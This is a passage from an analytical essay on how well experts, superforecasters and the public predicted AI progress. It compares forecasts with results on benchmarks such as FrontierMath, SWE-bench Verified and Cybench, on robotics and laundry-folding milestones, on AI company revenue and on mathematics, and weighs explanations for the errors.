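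The wording can't explain the reversed order of laundry and the Putnam, because both medians combine the two versions, but it could change the size of the forecast errors. If the versions also differed by a factor of two for the Putnam, they would give forecasts of about 24 and 48 years, while AI reached that milestone in about ten.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer and more likely to expect human-level AI early. In her FAQ on the survey's methods, Grace describes the resulting bias as small but still recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

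### Five benchmarks in 2025

The 2025 AI Digest survey shows errors over a single year in more detail. It covered five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and Epoch AI gives the median forecast and the result for each. The last column divides the expected gain by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
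| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs and requests | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer chores | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

(The AI Digest raised three of the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Anyone who answered FrontierMath before that had started from 2%.)

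On Cybench, the median forecaster predicted little more than half of the actual gain. Some respondents argued that the problems were hard, and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would hide good results, because a model that wins hacking contests invites scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and was wrong about what companies would publish.

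The forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, even though many of their arguments were sensible. They expected companies to train hard for this benchmark and knew that scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. But the median forecast was that a single model would solve 88% of the problems, while only 87% had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested. Epoch AI still finds the low result a little puzzling and thinks chance may be responsible.

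The results themselves can be uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so other models might have scored higher.

Forecasts of real-world outcomes were less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they expected to the correct figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name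 computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for such questions.

### Todd's review of 18 months

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers a longer period and more groups. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, assessed forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. He mostly compared published forecasts and his own LEAP answers with the latest results, without computing a Brier score or similar measure, so his review is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their exact size.

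Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

| Outcome | Whose forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
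| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel | 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

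Todd's LiveCodeBench Pro result is higher than the 33% that FRI reported for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the problem set keeps changing. By either figure, AI scored more than double the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026, and did so a year early.

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most but still far too low. He gives two main reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought in percentage points instead of ratios. A score that starts at 2% and reaches 4% in six months will reach 10% after two years if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 32% if it keeps doubling. Doubling can't continue near the top of the scale, which is where the SWE-bench forecasters went wrong.

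AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054, compared with the 2050 implied by the 2023 survey. Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

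Judging by famous predictions instead of panel medians can lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true. The other four were too optimistic: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site's operators are anonymous, and choosing prominent predictions favours bold ones, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But it fits Todd's finding that company leaders predicted faster progress than occurred, since Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made three of the four failed predictions.

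### Testing the explanations

Whatever explains the difference in accuracy between domains should also explain differences within a domain. This table sorts some of the forecasts by features that might affect accuracy.

| Milestone | Can a program check it? | Is one success enough? | Physical work? | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's 2030 score on FrontierMath | Yes | No | No | Early |
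| A Millennium problem | Yes, in Lean | Yes | No | Early |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Yes | No | No | Below |
| Matching the best virologists on a written test | Yes | No | No | Early |
| Holson's first robot challenges | No | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Folding laundry at a shop worker's speed | No | No | Yes | Late |
| Novices doing virology tasks with AI's help | No | No | Yes | Below |

Automatic checking fits most of the rows, and the mechanism is plausible because developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program marks the answers. Biology is a useful test because AI did better than forecast on a written exam and worse than forecast at helping beginners in a laboratory. But every milestone in this table that a program can check also involves no physical work, so we can't tell from the table whether automatic checking or the absence of physical work explains the pattern.

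A milestone can come earlier than forecast even when success can't be checked automatically. No program can reliably mark a history essay, but chatbots could write one worthy of a high grade well before early 2026, when Grace and colleagues' respondents expected it. Automatic checking also doesn't guarantee that a milestone will come early. Angry Birds is scored automatically, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best human players within three years, but few people cared enough to build a good AI player.

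The ease of checking answers also explains fast progress better than it explains forecasting errors, because researchers already knew in 2016 that a computer could check a proof. They may have relied too much on how hard the tasks are for people, who find laundry easier than LEGO, LEGO easier than the Putnam, and the Putnam easier than research. Their four median dates follow that order. This is only a guess about their reasoning, but it would explain why they were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about mathematics.

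The effects of limited training data and poor transfer are hard to separate. Robots have far less data to learn from than language models do, but Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of Holson's tasks. A lack of data therefore doesn't stop a robot from learning a task in one room, but it does make it harder for the robot to repeat the task in an unfamiliar house. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it is used.

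Hardware seems to matter less for the first demonstration than Holson expected, since the robots managed without force sensors, though it may still explain some of their slowness with laundry. The supply of robots can't explain the missed laundry forecast, because one robot would have been enough. Regulation can't explain it either, because folding shirts in a laboratory doesn't require a permit. In the virology trial, the models ran without their usual safety filters, so safeguards weren't why beginners did badly. Regulation is a better explanation for slow drug sales, but LEAP's drug forecasts haven't resolved yet.

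The choice of threshold explains a good part of the difference. Holson accepted one success on video, and robots met his milestones earlier than he forecast. They are late on the 2016 survey's laundry question, which required a shop worker's speed. If the survey had let robots take ten times as long as a person, as Rivière and Denain do, they would arguably have reached the milestone with T-shirts by early 2026, which is still up to four years late. A lenient threshold also can't explain the early mathematics results, since a FrontierMath score of 94% requires solving nearly every problem.

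### Late capabilities and late adoption

AI Impacts tried to keep adoption out of its questions. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as feasible once a well-funded top lab could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any lab would choose to. A milestone can therefore be reached up to a year before anyone demonstrates it. If OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took less than a year, solving a Millennium problem was already feasible by that definition in late 2025.

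The same survey asked one group when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The first group's estimate was 2047 and the second's was 2116, a gap of 69 years, even though the questions seem to describe the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or may have imagined employers actually replacing people, although the question told them not to. They had also just thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which might have made full automation seem further away.

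The laundry forecast was wrong about capability, since robots still can't fold as fast as a shop worker. AI could read many scans well without making radiologists obsolete, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and a hospital has to decide to do without them. The failure of the radiologist forecast therefore reflects adoption, and isn't evidence that AI was slow to learn to read scans.

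Adoption can be fast. Revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both beat the median forecasts, probably because a customer can start using a chatbot in minutes. Buying a humanoid takes longer and depends on factories, and most humanoids made in 2025 went to research and data collection. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

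### Few outcomes with shared causes

The number of settled questions makes the record look larger than it is, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores are quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks in the survey. If *n* forecast errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

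*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks count as about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred benchmarks would still count as fewer than two. Forecasters learn more from a second year, or from a different kind of task, than from another 20 benchmarks in the same year.

The remaining questions aren't a fair sample either. The two that dropped out, the AI Digest's on persuasion and FRI's on AI in schools, both concerned AI's effects on people. Benchmark questions are less likely to drop out, and mathematics has many benchmarks, so the remaining questions provide more evidence about mathematics than about household robotics. Losing questions about AI's effects on people may also exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated AI, since they overestimated public concern about it in 2025.

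Some forecasts can't yet be shown wrong because their dates are far off. If a researcher told AI Impacts in 2016 that robots would fold laundry in 2045, that forecast can't yet be called too pessimistic, whereas a forecast of 2020 has already proved too optimistic. Brooks's long-range robot predictions can't yet be judged either. In mathematics, the errors exposed so far have mostly been pessimistic, because AI reached the milestones decades before the median forecast dates.

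### Expertise or optimism

Todd's ranking puts AI experts ahead of superforecasters, as FRI's 2022 tournament did on its AI benchmarks. The experts may have known more, or they may just have been more optimistic in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate. If it was only optimism, a slower period would reverse the ranking.

The virology trial was a small test of whether optimism alone explains which group forecasts best. AI helped beginners less than most people had forecast, and the superforecasters, who had given the lowest success rates, came closest. On AI benchmarks, where AI beat expectations, the group with the highest forecasts did well. Both results are what one would expect if optimism were the whole explanation. But the experts in the two studies came from different fields, so knowledge of AI could still have helped with the AI benchmarks.

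Optimistic forecasters weren't always more accurate, even on benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest but did no better, because the median forecast was already close to the actual scores on most benchmarks.

There is a way to separate the two. For a set of forecasts, the mean squared error splits into

(mean error)² + variance of the errors.

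Mean squared error is the sum of the squared mean error, which reflects general optimism or pessimism, and the variance of the errors, which depends on whether the forecaster knows which benchmarks will rise more than others. On the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. The mean error is −6.6 points and the mean squared error is 152, of which the squared mean error contributes 43. Raising every forecast by 6.6 points would have removed only about 28% of the squared error. The rest is variance, which came from forecasts that were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench.

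Four medians can't show whether experts have that knowledge. Once more questions settle, FRI could make the same calculation for each LEAP member and see whether the experts' advantage remains without their higher average.

Part of the experts' advantage in 2022 seems to have come from knowledge, since some superforecasters' first MATH forecasts took little account of scores already published. But expertise helped little with unsolved mathematics. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar median forecasts for a Millennium problem, and the AI researchers in the 2024 survey, all of whom had published at leading venues, were off by nearly three decades.
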